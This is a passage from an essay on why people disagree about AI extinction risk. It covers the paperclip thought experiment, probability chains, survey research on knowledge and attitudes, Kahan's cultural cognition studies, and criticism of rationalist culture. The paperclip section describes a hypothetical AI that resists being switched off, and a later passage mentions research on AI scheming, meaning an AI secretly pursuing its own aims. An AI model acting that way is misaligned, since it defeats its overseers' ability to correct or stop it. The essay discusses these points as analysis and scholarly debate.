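Stanovich uses "decoupling" to mean an ability that a test can measure, while Nerst uses it to mean a rule about what counts as fair in a conversation. Only a lack of the ability would count as missing background, and a person can have the ability and still reject the rule. A barrister, for example, may reason well about imaginary cases and still ask what her opponent will do with a concession.

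### Two listeners and a paperclip machine

In practice, it is hard to tell inability from refusal. Imagine two people who hear about the paperclip maximiser.

The first accepts, for the sake of argument, that the machine is far more capable than people and that its only goal is to make paperclips. Instrumental convergence then gives it reason to collect metal and energy and to stop anyone from switching it off. She concludes that great intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals, and that a machine could kill people without hating them. The silly goal helps her see this because she can't blame the harm on an evil purpose.

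The second listener asks who is telling the story and why. According to *Context Windows*, an essay on such disagreements, contextualisers want to know whom an idea affects and which groups are promoting it. The listener notices that the speaker works for an AI company, and wonders whether the story is meant to make its product sound powerful. He asks why they are discussing paperclips when people are losing their jobs, and why anyone would build such a machine.

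The first listener may think the second has missed the point, and she is right if the point is only what would follow from the premises, because the speaker's motives can't make that reasoning wrong. But people usually tell the story to make an audience take real AI systems more seriously, so the premises have to resemble something that somebody might build. The second listener's question about who would build the machine is then a good one, since the core argument also depends on what companies and governments will do. And if he can't check the technical steps himself, the speaker's motives are some of the little evidence he has. The first listener may mistakenly conclude that a disaster is likely, when the story has only shown that it is conceivable.

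One way to tell whether someone who doubts the paperclip thought experiment lacks the background to follow it is to ask what the machine would do if it existed exactly as described. If he answers that it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, he has understood the story and his doubts deserve a reply. If he can only repeat that nobody needs so many paperclips, he probably does lack the background, as the knowledge-deficit view claims.

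### Multiplying the steps

As with Carlsmith's premises, small differences in confidence about each step can lead to large differences in confidence about the conclusion. If an argument has five independent steps and a listener gives each an 80% chance, the conclusion has about a 33% chance. If she gives each step 95%, it has about a 77% chance. So if a lack of background makes someone slightly less sure of each step, she could find the conclusion unlikely when she would otherwise have found it likely.

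The steps of the argument about AI are not independent, however, because several of them depend on how capable AI systems become. A listener who multiplies the chances together therefore has to estimate each one assuming the earlier steps are true. Suppose he thinks there is a 75% chance that AI systems become enormously capable. If they do, he gives each of the five steps a 95% chance, and if they don't, he gives each 35%. Within each case he treats the steps as independent. Each step on its own still has an 80% chance, but the chance that all five are true is 58%, compared with 33% if the steps were fully independent.

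Dependence between the steps can also lower the result. If dangerous systems misbehave where everyone can see it, companies may become more careful about releasing them, so if one step is true, a later one becomes less likely. If we know only that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be anything from zero to 80%.

Carlsmith's conditional probabilities avoid this problem, but the result can still depend on how an author divides the argument. If an audience would give one step a round 80%, but the author splits it into three and the audience gives each part 80%, the estimate for the whole step falls to 51%. The product also covers only one route to disaster, so the total risk may be higher.

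A low overall probability can still be well reasoned. Carlsmith's own first estimate was about 5%, and he surely understood the argument he had written out. A philosopher who finds the case for instrumental convergence weak has a good reason to give that step a low number. But a listener who has no idea what to make of the five steps might give each of them 50%, which multiplies to about 3%. We therefore need to know people's reasons for their estimates to tell whether they have rejected the argument or failed to follow it.

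The ordinary distrust of long chains of reasoning also has some merit. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about absurdity suggests that people prefer a direct impression because abstract reasoning seems to leave more room for error and overconfidence. This distrust would keep a listener from mistakenly treating a conclusion as proved because each of the five steps leading to it seemed plausible.

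### How well knowledge predicts attitudes

The best-known objection to the knowledge-deficit view comes from surveys. Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries over about 15 years from 1989. The surveys tested knowledge with short quizzes, with questions such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves (they don't), and asked for opinions about science in general or particular fields. For each survey, the researchers estimated how well knowledge predicted a favourable attitude after allowing for age, sex and education, then averaged the results.

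The average coefficient was 0.08. Someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average (greater than that of about 84% of people) had an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If half of the people with average knowledge approved of science, about 53% of these better-informed people would. For general knowledge and general attitudes to science, the coefficient was 0.14. General knowledge hardly predicted attitudes to genetically modified food, and its link with attitudes to environmental science was slightly negative.

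Knowledge may also strengthen opinions without determining whether they are positive or negative. Allum and colleagues cite a British study in which high knowledge of agricultural biotechnology was associated with both very positive and very negative views of it.

The link between knowledge of science and positive attitudes to it is weak but widespread. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed a 2018 survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries and found a coefficient of 0.158 for general attitudes to science. People with more knowledge were more positive in every country except Morocco. This doesn't prove that knowledge changes attitudes, because people who like science may learn more about it. The paper also notes that experiments that gave people information have had mixed results at best.

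Defenders of the view can reply that a quiz about lasers measures the wrong knowledge, and the meta-analysis gives them some support. When the coefficients in its model are added up, the link with attitudes to genetically modified food is about 0.03 for general scientific knowledge and 0.07 for knowledge of biology and genetics. Knowledge of the subject was therefore more strongly linked to these attitudes, though the link was still weak. The pattern is inconsistent, however, because knowledge of biology predicted attitudes to environmental science better than attitudes to modified food.

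Short quizzes are also imprecise, which tends to make a link look weaker than it is. They test facts, so they can't show whether people who understand a particular argument accept its conclusion, and the rationalist version of this view depends on whether they do.

### The charge of self-flattery

Critics have also long complained that the knowledge-deficit view blames the public for disagreeing with scientists and encourages officials to be paternalistic. Sturgis and colleagues call such concerns entirely reasonable. Talk of decoupling is open to a similar complaint, because people who like the term tend to think they are good at decoupling. The title of Drossbucket's *The cognitive decoupling elite* (2018) comes from the blogger Sarah Constantin, who speculated that there might be such an elite, made up of smart people who reason well about probabilities. A theory deserves suspicion from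 its supporters when it implies that they think more clearly than their opponents.

The psychology behind the label is also less well established than it sounds. In her later post on Drossbucket, Keer credits the writer David Chapman with pointing out that even toddlers can pretend a banana is a telephone, so this basic ability can't be what separates rational adults from irrational ones. She also wonders whether people who do well on the reasoning tests have simply had more practice with logic.

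Considering an idea in isolation can also cause mistakes. Maxwell Tabarrok, who is sympathetic to decoupling, describes one in *A high decoupling failure*. People who treat what the law should allow and what society should approve of as separate questions can overlook that law and social approval affect each other.

A flattering theory may still be true, and scientists do have to isolate one factor at a time. The Uehiro Centre's *Decoupling contextualising and rationality* (2022), an essay from an Oxford ethics centre, offers another defence of decoupling: without it, people who explore a sensitive question risk denunciation for conclusions they reject. *Decoupling vs contextualizing norms*, an essay on the EA Forum, concedes that people can abuse either style. A rigid decoupler may be defenceless against someone who uses true statements to do harm, and a rigid contextualiser can dismiss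 any unwelcome claim by alleging a hidden agenda.

Yudkowsky has a better answer to the charge of paternalism, because he makes the explainer responsible for closing the inferential distance. If the audience thinks the speaker is crazy, the speaker has probably skipped a step. But a believer can also use inferential distance as an excuse, blaming any disagreement on steps the other person hasn't taken yet, even when that person is Yann LeCun, who has spent his career on AI. To avoid this, people who hold the view have to say in advance who should find the argument convincing.

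### Predictions about education and knowledge of AI

If the rationalist version is right, people who know more about the argument and about how developers train AI should worry more about losing control of it. General education, even a chemistry degree, should matter less. People who can restate the argument correctly should accept it more often than people who can't, and most objections should be misunderstandings. A patient explanation should also persuade more people than a slogan, whoever gives it.

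The original knowledge-deficit view predicts that better-informed people will be closer to expert opinion, which would make them more hopeful about AI, since most AI experts are. The view discussed in this section predicts that people who can follow the argument will be more worried about extinction. Both predictions could be right, because knowledge could make people more hopeful about AI in general but more worried about extinction. Both would be weakened if knowledge mainly pushed people further towards the opinions of their own side, as the psychologist Dan Kahan and his colleagues found with climate change.

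## The view that people accept the conclusions of their own group

On some public questions, the best-informed people disagree with each other the most. We would expect the opposite if people rejected technical arguments because they lacked the background to follow them. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, has studied this pattern in American disputes over climate change, nuclear power and guns. He thinks that on a small number of heated questions, people use what they know to defend their own group's position.

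### From the cultural theory of risk to cultural cognition

Kahan started from *Risk and Culture*, a 1982 book by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They argued that people can't worry about every danger, and that which ones they pick depends partly on the kind of society they want to live in. A danger gives people a reason to restrict whoever causes it, so people more easily believe that something is dangerous if they already dislike it.

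Kahan and his collaborators turned this theory into predictions that a survey could test. Cultural cognition is their name for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea to the environment. People who respect rank and dislike interference sense that alarm about the environment would lead to restrictions on the commerce and industry they value. People who want more equality and collective care already blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they readily believe that these activities are also dangerous.

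In Kahan's account, the conflict is between different parts of the public, rather than between scientists and the public as in the knowledge-deficit view. Each part may include people who know a lot of science.

### The two worldview scales

Kahan and his collaborators measure worldview on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. For example, people score as more egalitarian if they agree that inequality between rich and poor, white people and people of colour, and men and women should be dramatically reduced. They also score as more communitarian if they agree that "Government should put limits on the choices individuals can make" for the good of society.

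The two scales together produce four groups, and different risks divide different pairs. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagree most about environmental and technological risks. Kahan reports on the blog of his Cultural Cognition Project that the legalisation of marijuana and prostitution tends to divide the other two groups, hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists. A single left-right scale would not distinguish these two kinds of dispute.

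The scales overlap only modestly with party. In the 2012 study, the average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet these two groups disagreed about climate change more than the study's measures of party and ideology would predict for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

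### Being wrong is cheap and dissent is expensive

Kahan argues that intelligent people would reason this way because of how a belief affects the person who holds it. Kahan and colleagues imagine a hierarchical individualist at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who tells his coworkers that climate change worries him, and an English professor in Boston who tells hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Both might lose friends. But whether they are right or wrong about the climate, their individual votes and purchases have no noticeable effect on it. Each is therefore better off with beliefs that avoid conflict at work.

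Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition. It needn't be conscious, and it takes little scientific knowledge, since almost anyone can tell what their friends think. People who know more science have the same incentive to reason this way as everyone else, but their knowledge helps them find evidence for their group's position and explain away evidence against it. Such reasoning is sensible for each person but can be disastrous for everyone, because a society in which everyone does it will be slow to agree about a real danger.

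The argument that people lose something by disagreeing with their group is plausible, but the 2012 study did not measure such losses. The researchers offered the argument as a provisional interpretation that needed experimental support.

### Science literacy and worry about climate change

The 2012 study tested the knowledge-deficit view against cultural cognition in a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk that climate change posed to human health, safety or prosperity from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). They also answered true-or-false questions about basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information. In one problem, participants had to find the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a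 dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

People who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy worried very slightly less about climate change. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. If the public underrated climate change because it didn't understand the science, people with higher scores should have worried more. On his blog at the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan explained to a reporter that people who were less concerned about climate change got an average of 12.6 out of 22 questions right, and people who were more concerned got 12.3.

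Worldview predicted people's risk ratings far better. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. The knowledge-deficit view could still explain this gap if people follow their group only because they can't assess the evidence for themselves. In that case, the gap should be smallest among people who know the most science and reason best with numbers.

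The gap between the two groups was largest among people with the highest scores. As scores rose, egalitarian communitarians became a little more concerned (a correlation of 0.08) and hierarchical individualists a little less (−0.12). These opposite trends mostly cancelled out in the sample as a whole, so knowledge seemed to make little difference. The gap over nuclear power widened in the same way.

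This famous result is easy to exaggerate. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in concern among hierarchical individualists, and 0.08 for less than 1% among egalitarian communitarians. The gap between the worldviews was already large among people with low scores, and knowledge widened it modestly. Still, the finding is strong evidence against the hope that more science education would close the gap.

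The survey also can't show that knowledge caused the gap to widen. People who score well on science quizzes may follow the news more closely and so hear more from commentators on their own side. They may also have a clearer idea of which opinion goes with their values, while less informed people answer more haphazardly. Testing whether people bend evidence to suit their side requires giving them identical evidence and changing only its political meaning.

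### The skin cream and the gun ban

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,111 American adults, whom YouGov recruited in 2013, the results of an invented study and asked which of two conclusions the results supported. Some participants saw a study of a new cream for skin rashes, and others saw one comparing cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not.

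All participants saw the same four numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings for some of them, which reversed the right answer. In one version of the gun study, the table looked like this, without the last column:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share of cities where crime increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

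The largest number is the 223 cities with a ban where crime increased, which makes the ban look harmful. Crime decreased in only 75 cities with a ban, but comparing these two numbers leaves out the cities without one. Another tempting comparison, between the 223 and the 107 cities without a ban where crime increased, is misleading because far more cities had a ban (298) than did not (128).

The right method is to compare the share of cities in each group where crime increased. Crime increased in 223 of 298 cities with a ban, or 75%, and in 107 of 128 cities without one, or 84%. Crime was therefore more likely to fall in cities with a ban. The researchers chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59% of all participants got it wrong.

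When the table was about skin cream, more numerate participants did better, and participants' politics made no difference. Among those in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% chose the right answer for the skin cream table, but only 57% did for the gun table.

Party and ideology explained much of the difference. In the version above, the tempting wrong answer was that bans increase crime, which conflicts with liberal Democrats' politics. Highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than less numerate ones. With the headings swapped, the tempting answer was that bans reduce crime, and highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 points more likely to answer correctly than less numerate ones. When the tempting answer suited participants' politics, numeracy gave them no reliable advantage.

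The researchers conclude that highly numerate people stopped at their first impression when they liked it and did the arithmetic when they didn't. Partisans were more likely to find the right answer when it suited them, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate, a pattern called the motivated-numeracy effect. Less numerate people did worse than highly numerate people even when the right answer suited them, so participants weren't just reciting their party's line.

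The key result is the 20-point difference between those two gaps, which has a margin of error of 16 points. The true difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36, so confirming the effect will require larger studies.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Most attempts have not confirmed it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reviews earlier work and lists one team that found the effect again, in Australia, six that did not, and three with mixed results. The review puts *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) in the mixed group, but the philosophical article *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* counts it among the studies that did not find the effect.

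Kahan had a good answer to at least one of the failures. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported failing to replicate his result. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, reproduces the emails that followed. Kahan objected that their sample, which a commenter put at 55 people, was much smaller than his and varied too little in numeracy and politics. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman conceded that they had few conservatives, but stood by the report because each participant had done more tasks and the results had gone in the opposite direction. Extra tasks measure each person more precisely, but they can't show how conservatives would have answered.

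Kahan has argued that small convenience samples don't contain the right spread of ordinary Americans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used 2,355 adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits members at random, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. The original participants came from YouGov's opt-in panel, so the newer sample is better by Kahan's standard.

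In January 2022, each participant saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, which used the four numbers from the original study. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, so political identity affected how they read the evidence. More numerate participants were more accurate, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited them, so they were no more partisan than the others.

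The results for gun control alone went against the original finding. Politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among those above average. The change was not statistically significant, and each topic had only about 470 participants, so this is weak evidence that numeracy reduces bias. The combined result for all five topics is much stronger evidence that numeracy does not generally increase bias.

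Politics doesn't always affect how people read tables of data, even on divisive subjects. In Maguire and colleagues' *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), 1,114 people interpreted data on topics such as masks, lockdowns and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every topic.

These replications undermine the 2012 survey less. A table takes a minute to read, but people form opinions about climate change over years of conversation and news, which give a knowledgeable person many more chances to collect arguments for one side. The replications do weaken Kahan's explanation of the survey result, because they showed no sign that skilled reasoners use their skill more selectively than other people.

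### Prior beliefs without loyalty

Another objection is that people could show the same pattern even if they had no wish to protect their identity. Stagnaro and colleagues credit this objection to a 2021 paper by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand. Liberals and conservatives already have different beliefs about whether gun bans work, so different results surprise them, and anyone who sees a surprising result has reason to check it. A shopkeeper will recount the till if it holds ten times the usual takings, but not if it holds the usual amount. She recounts because she thinks a surprising total is more likely to be a mistake, not because she wants a lower one.

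This habit would produce Kahan's result on the gun table. A liberal who believes that bans reduce crime sees the number 223, finds it surprising, looks again and, if she is good with numbers, finds the right answer. When the headings are swapped, her first impression matches what she expected, so she doesn't look again.

The original data contain a hint that prior beliefs matter. Participants were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer was that crime had increased, even after the researchers allowed for politics and numeracy. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides already expected a gun ban to be ineffective.

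Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, compared the two explanations with 1,000 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They found a motivated-numeracy effect when they grouped people by their prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues instead found that participants were 6 points more accurate when the right answer matched their prior beliefs, and a further 8 points more accurate when it suited their politics. Neither effect grew with numeracy. Prior belief therefore seems to explain only part of the influence of politics.

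Yu and Opfer also drew the same data as coloured lines, so that people could see the shares without calculating them. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, whether or not the right answer suited people's politics. Many of the mistakes must therefore have come from difficult arithmetic. This supports the knowledge-deficit view to some extent, since a clearer explanation helped partisans avoid those mistakes.

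*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* also argues that the motivated numeracy effect does not involve motivated reasoning. On Kahan's own account, people are motivated to start reasoning when they dislike their first impression, but the reasoning they then do is sound. People who stop too early are still at fault, but for neglect rather than distortion.

Prior beliefs are hard to separate completely from group loyalty, because people get many of their beliefs from their group. Someone who has never read a study of gun control may reasonably rely on friends and newspapers that have been right before. If he believes them because he trusts them, good evidence from another source he trusts could change his mind, but if he is afraid of losing his friends, it might only make him keep quiet or look for a flaw in it.

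### Worldviews outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is limited and mixed. The Australian team found motivated numeracy using data about climate change. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues used the worldview scales and a question about immigration, and did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised. Their experiment was not an exact replication of the original, because it also included an exercise to make people reason more actively.

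The scales may not work well in every country. Their statements combine attitudes that often go together in American politics, such as respect for rank and dislike of government. In a country where conservatives support a large welfare state, a researcher could infer less about which side a person is on from agreement with the statement about government limits. A weak result there could mean that people don't follow their groups, or that the scales failed to identify the groups.

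### Predictions about AI

Kahan stresses that most risks never divide people by worldview. Americans don't split this way over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether radiation from mobile phones is dangerous. A belief can come to signal which side someone is on, either through political calculation or by accident. Until that happens, the Cultural Cognition Project expects people who know more science to hold beliefs closer to the best evidence, mainly because they are better at recognising "who knows what about what".

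The view therefore predicts that, as long as no position on AI risk marks membership in a group, people with different worldviews will worry about equally, and the best-informed people will agree with one another at least as much as everyone else does. If a position comes to mark group membership, the view predicts that a gap will open between people with different worldviews and will be widest among the best informed.

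A survey could easily miss the second pattern. Suppose that 50% of egalitarian communitarians and 45% of hierarchical individualists who know little about AI fear human extinction, and that the figures among the best informed are 70% and 30%. If the two groups are the same size, the overall average rises only from 47.5% to 50%, so knowledge seems to make almost no difference. To test the prediction, researchers have to measure the effect of knowledge within each group.

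The first prediction is harder to apply to AI extinction risk than to antibiotics, because there is no expert consensus for well-informed people to find. AI researchers' estimates vary so widely that a person who is good at recognising experts could end up with almost any of them. Disagreement among well-informed people would support the group view only if their opinions differed by worldview or another group identity.

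The theory can also be made to fit any result. If surveys find no division over AI, a defender can say that the issue hasn't yet become a badge of group membership, and if they find one, that it has. Researchers can avoid this by testing separately whether people associate a position on AI with a side, for example by asking them to guess the politics of a stranger who fears AI. They should also say in advance which side will worry more. Kahan's account of industry suggests that egalitarian communitarians will, because fear of AI would justify restrictions on large companies. But people who value hierarchy may also fear a technology that upsets established authority, in which case AI might divide the public more the way marijuana does.

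The replications support the general expectation that once sides form over AI, people will read the evidence more favourably to their own, but they give little reason to expect the best reasoners to be the most biased. The 2012 survey is better evidence for a wide gap among informed people, but even there the gap widened only slightly.

The view may explain the beliefs of rationalists better than those of the public. Most people can say whatever they like about superintelligence without upsetting anyone they know. Someone who works at an AI safety organisation and lives in a shared house with other rationalists could lose friends, and perhaps a job, by deciding that the danger is imaginary. An employee of an AI company may face the opposite pressure. But a false belief can also harm both of them, because they have staked their careers on it and their work might affect what happens. Kahan's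 argument that mistakes do the individual almost no harm applies much better to the refinery worker than to them.

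## The view that the rationalists' own culture explains the gap

Some critics attribute the gap to the people making the argument, not to the audience as in the knowledge-deficit view and Kahan's theory. Rationalists are a small group with their own forums, funders and ways of reasoning. The critics think the main thing to explain is why rationalists came to expect a catastrophe, and that the customs that led them to expect one also put other people off.

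### Epistemic culture and the field of AI safety

An epistemic culture, a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, is the set of shared practices by which a community decides what counts as evidence, expertise and a good argument. These practices differ a lot even between respected fields. A medical researcher tests a drug in a randomised trial, a historian reads letters to find out why a war began, and a mathematician wants a proof. People learn these practices from colleagues and soon stop noticing them, so an outsider may reject a conclusion mainly because the method behind it is unfamiliar.

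Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applied the idea to AI in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The paper covers rationalists, effective altruists, researchers on existential risk and people drawn to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They argue that these groups have merged into one community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: building a community online through forums and career advice, forecasting the progress of AI, writing research papers on AI safety, and running prize competitions.

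Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. If she later writes one herself, she adds to what the next student will read. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon give both students a reason to hurry, and donors make it easier to do the work full time. The show notes to *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

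Some insiders have noticed the same loop. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, discusses newcomers who reason that they can multiply their impact by recruiting others like themselves. It calls this a "pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everyone followed it, nobody would be left to do the research.

A loop like this would help a field grow whether or not its central belief was true. Cancer researchers also recruit students, award prizes and publish findings that attract more recruits. Ahmed and her colleagues describe one community in detail but do not compare it closely with others, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusual in this respect.

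### Who the members are

The best evidence on who belongs to the community comes from its own surveys. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that 5,975 readers of Scott Alexander's blog took part. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares their answers with those of American adults in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running national study. The table also includes 558 respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey and 2,078 to the 2024 survey of effective altruists.

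| | Astral Codex Ten readers | LessWrong users | Effective altruists | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 88% | 89% | 69% | 45% |
| Average age | 38 | 31 | 32 | 50 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 88% | 70% | – | 36% |
| Not religious | 77% | 91% | – | 27% |

In the LessWrong survey, 56% of respondents worked in or studied computing, including 16% in AI, and another 11% were in engineering or mathematics. Most rationalists therefore work in or study STEM fields.

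Most respondents to the 2024 Astral Codex Ten survey described their politics as "liberal" (35%) or "social democratic" (30%). Only about 20% called themselves libertarians, although Han says the rationalist community has a reputation for leaning libertarian. The survey had 5,981 respondents, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024). In 2025, 65% of respondents were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. Among effective altruists, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and under 5% on the right or centre-right.

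Most of these people grew up with religion. About two thirds of Astral Codex Ten's readers reported a Protestant or Catholic family background. Many of them have therefore already decided that people they loved and respected were wrong about something important, which may make it easier to do so again.

Small differences in the table mean little. AI tools wrote much of the code for the comparison with the General Social Survey, its author warns. The blog's readers include people outside the United States, and the national figures look unadjusted, since women make up 55% of that sample but only about 51% of American adults. Self-selection is a deeper problem. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains that many effective altruists don't respond, and that there is no complete count to check a sample against.

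Even so, the surveys contradict some impressions that outsiders get from reading the forums. 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, though Alexander's comment section had seemed to him full of people demanding harsh punishment for crime. Among the LessWrong respondents, 60% had never been to a meetup, 84% had never had a relationship with someone they met through the community, and only 12% saw other members in person all the time. Critics' description of a community whose members live together and date each other may fit AI safety researchers in Berkeley much better than it fits the typical reader.

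The community's make-up also complicates the cultural explanation. If young, male, irreligious programmers tend to find the argument convincing wherever they hear it, the community's customs may explain little of the gap.

### Putting numbers on events that happen once

Outsiders who read rationalist writing soon notice that it gives percentages, even for events that can happen only once. These numbers can expose hidden disagreements. Two people who both call a disaster "possible" may find that one means 1% and the other 40%. Forecasters can also use the numbers to check their own judgment. If someone gives each of 100 events a 10% chance and about ten happen, her forecasts are well calibrated and deserve some trust.

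Most people are used to percentages that come from counting something, such as the share of patients who recovered after taking a drug. A 10% chance of human extinction sounds like one of these, but it isn't based on a count. Han complains that rationalist prose is "crowded with noisy numbers". The complaint is partly justified here, because a good record of predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the chance of extinction well, and nobody can build up a record on extinction. But refusing to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty, and a government that spends nothing on the danger is acting as though the chance were very small.

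### Imaginary countries

Thought experiments let a writer change one thing and keep everything else the same. Han discusses an essay in which Yudkowsky asks why poverty has survived a hundredfold rise in productivity, and whether a universal basic income could end it. Yudkowsky invents a country, Anoxistan, whose government gives good food and a huge apartment to every citizen who can't afford better. He uses the story to ask whether people could still be poor if they had plenty of almost everything.

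Han calls the result a "didactic one-man show" that hardly engages with research on basic income. Readers who want to know what happens when real people receive cash will agree, because they can't learn that from an invented country. Yudkowsky has a better reason to rely on invented examples when the subject is AI. Governments and charities can test cash payments, but nobody can test a superintelligent machine before it exists. As with the paperclip machine, though, listeners need some reason to think that real machines will fit the story.

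### Forum posts in place of papers

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they can get detailed comments quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in slower fields. People who expect human-level AI within two years see little point in waiting for reviewers.

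When David Krueger, the Montreal professor, asked researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual journals and conferences, they said that they already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger wrote that some established academics see LessWrong's users as being on "mount stupid", the point at which people know a little about a subject and are overconfident about it.

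Length can also put readers off. Han read a Yudkowsky post of about 7,700 words and found only at the end that the top comment had picked out one paragraph that summarised most of it.

Machine-learning researchers in universities differ less than this suggests. They too post papers online before review, and Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. But peer review offers at least a chance of criticism from strangers who don't share the author's assumptions. To join the Alignment Forum, by contrast, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. An academic who has never heard of the author has little to judge by except the argument, which may take hours to check.

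### Acting on strange conclusions

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan describes two virtues that rationalists admire. One is "taking ideas seriously", which means working out everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. The other is "agency", or pursuing a goal even by unusual means or by breaking rules. These virtues help explain why some people gave up other careers for AI safety when almost nobody had heard of it. They can also be dangerous, because nobody has tested the consequences of a brand-new theory of how to live, whereas enough people have lived in the normal way that we know roughly how it turns out.

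To an outsider, a person who follows an argument wherever it leads may seem to lack common sense. Outsiders also encounter AI risk alongside other strange ideas. LessWrong has hosted posts on transhumanism (using technology to go beyond human limits), on what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics", and on whether AI systems might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. A visitor who finds one of these absurd has some reason to trust the site less about extinction. Rationalists know this, and one well-known post advises them to treat their "weirdness points" as limited. Han thinks the community now rewards strangeness, including strangeness for show.

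Most people, however, have never read a LessWrong post and hear about AI from the news, films and the companies that sell it. Rationalist habits may explain much about how academics and readers of the blogs responded to the argument, but they can hardly explain directly why most Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

### Insularity

The academics who once found the field fringe, or too much like a religion, were partly reacting to its members' close ties. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knows is much easier, because he has to vet a stranger. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of another safety organisation and has hired people from Coefficient Giving, the field's big funder. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled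 such ties in good faith, but they still look like conflicts of interest.

Closeness can affect the research too. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who compare work on scheming with studies from about 50 years ago that claimed to have taught apes language. Scheming is when an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The researchers fear that people who already worry about AI will read too much into a model's odd behaviour, and note that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers reporting it. They want stronger evidence because they take the danger seriously.

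Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, says people in AI safety take it for granted that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal, an assumption that he says "approaches dogma". But animals descend from ancestors that had to survive as single, continuous bodies to reproduce, and AI systems do not. MIRI could reply that instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct, but it would still be assuming a machine that pursues lasting goals in the world. Drexler's complaint is that the field wrongly treats such machines as inevitable.

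### High-demand groups

The harshest comparison is with cults. Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with such groups, counts perhaps half a dozen groups within the community that developed very strange beliefs. The best known, the Zizians, have links to six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, a project to build a complete theory of psychology ended with staff fighting one another through occult rituals.

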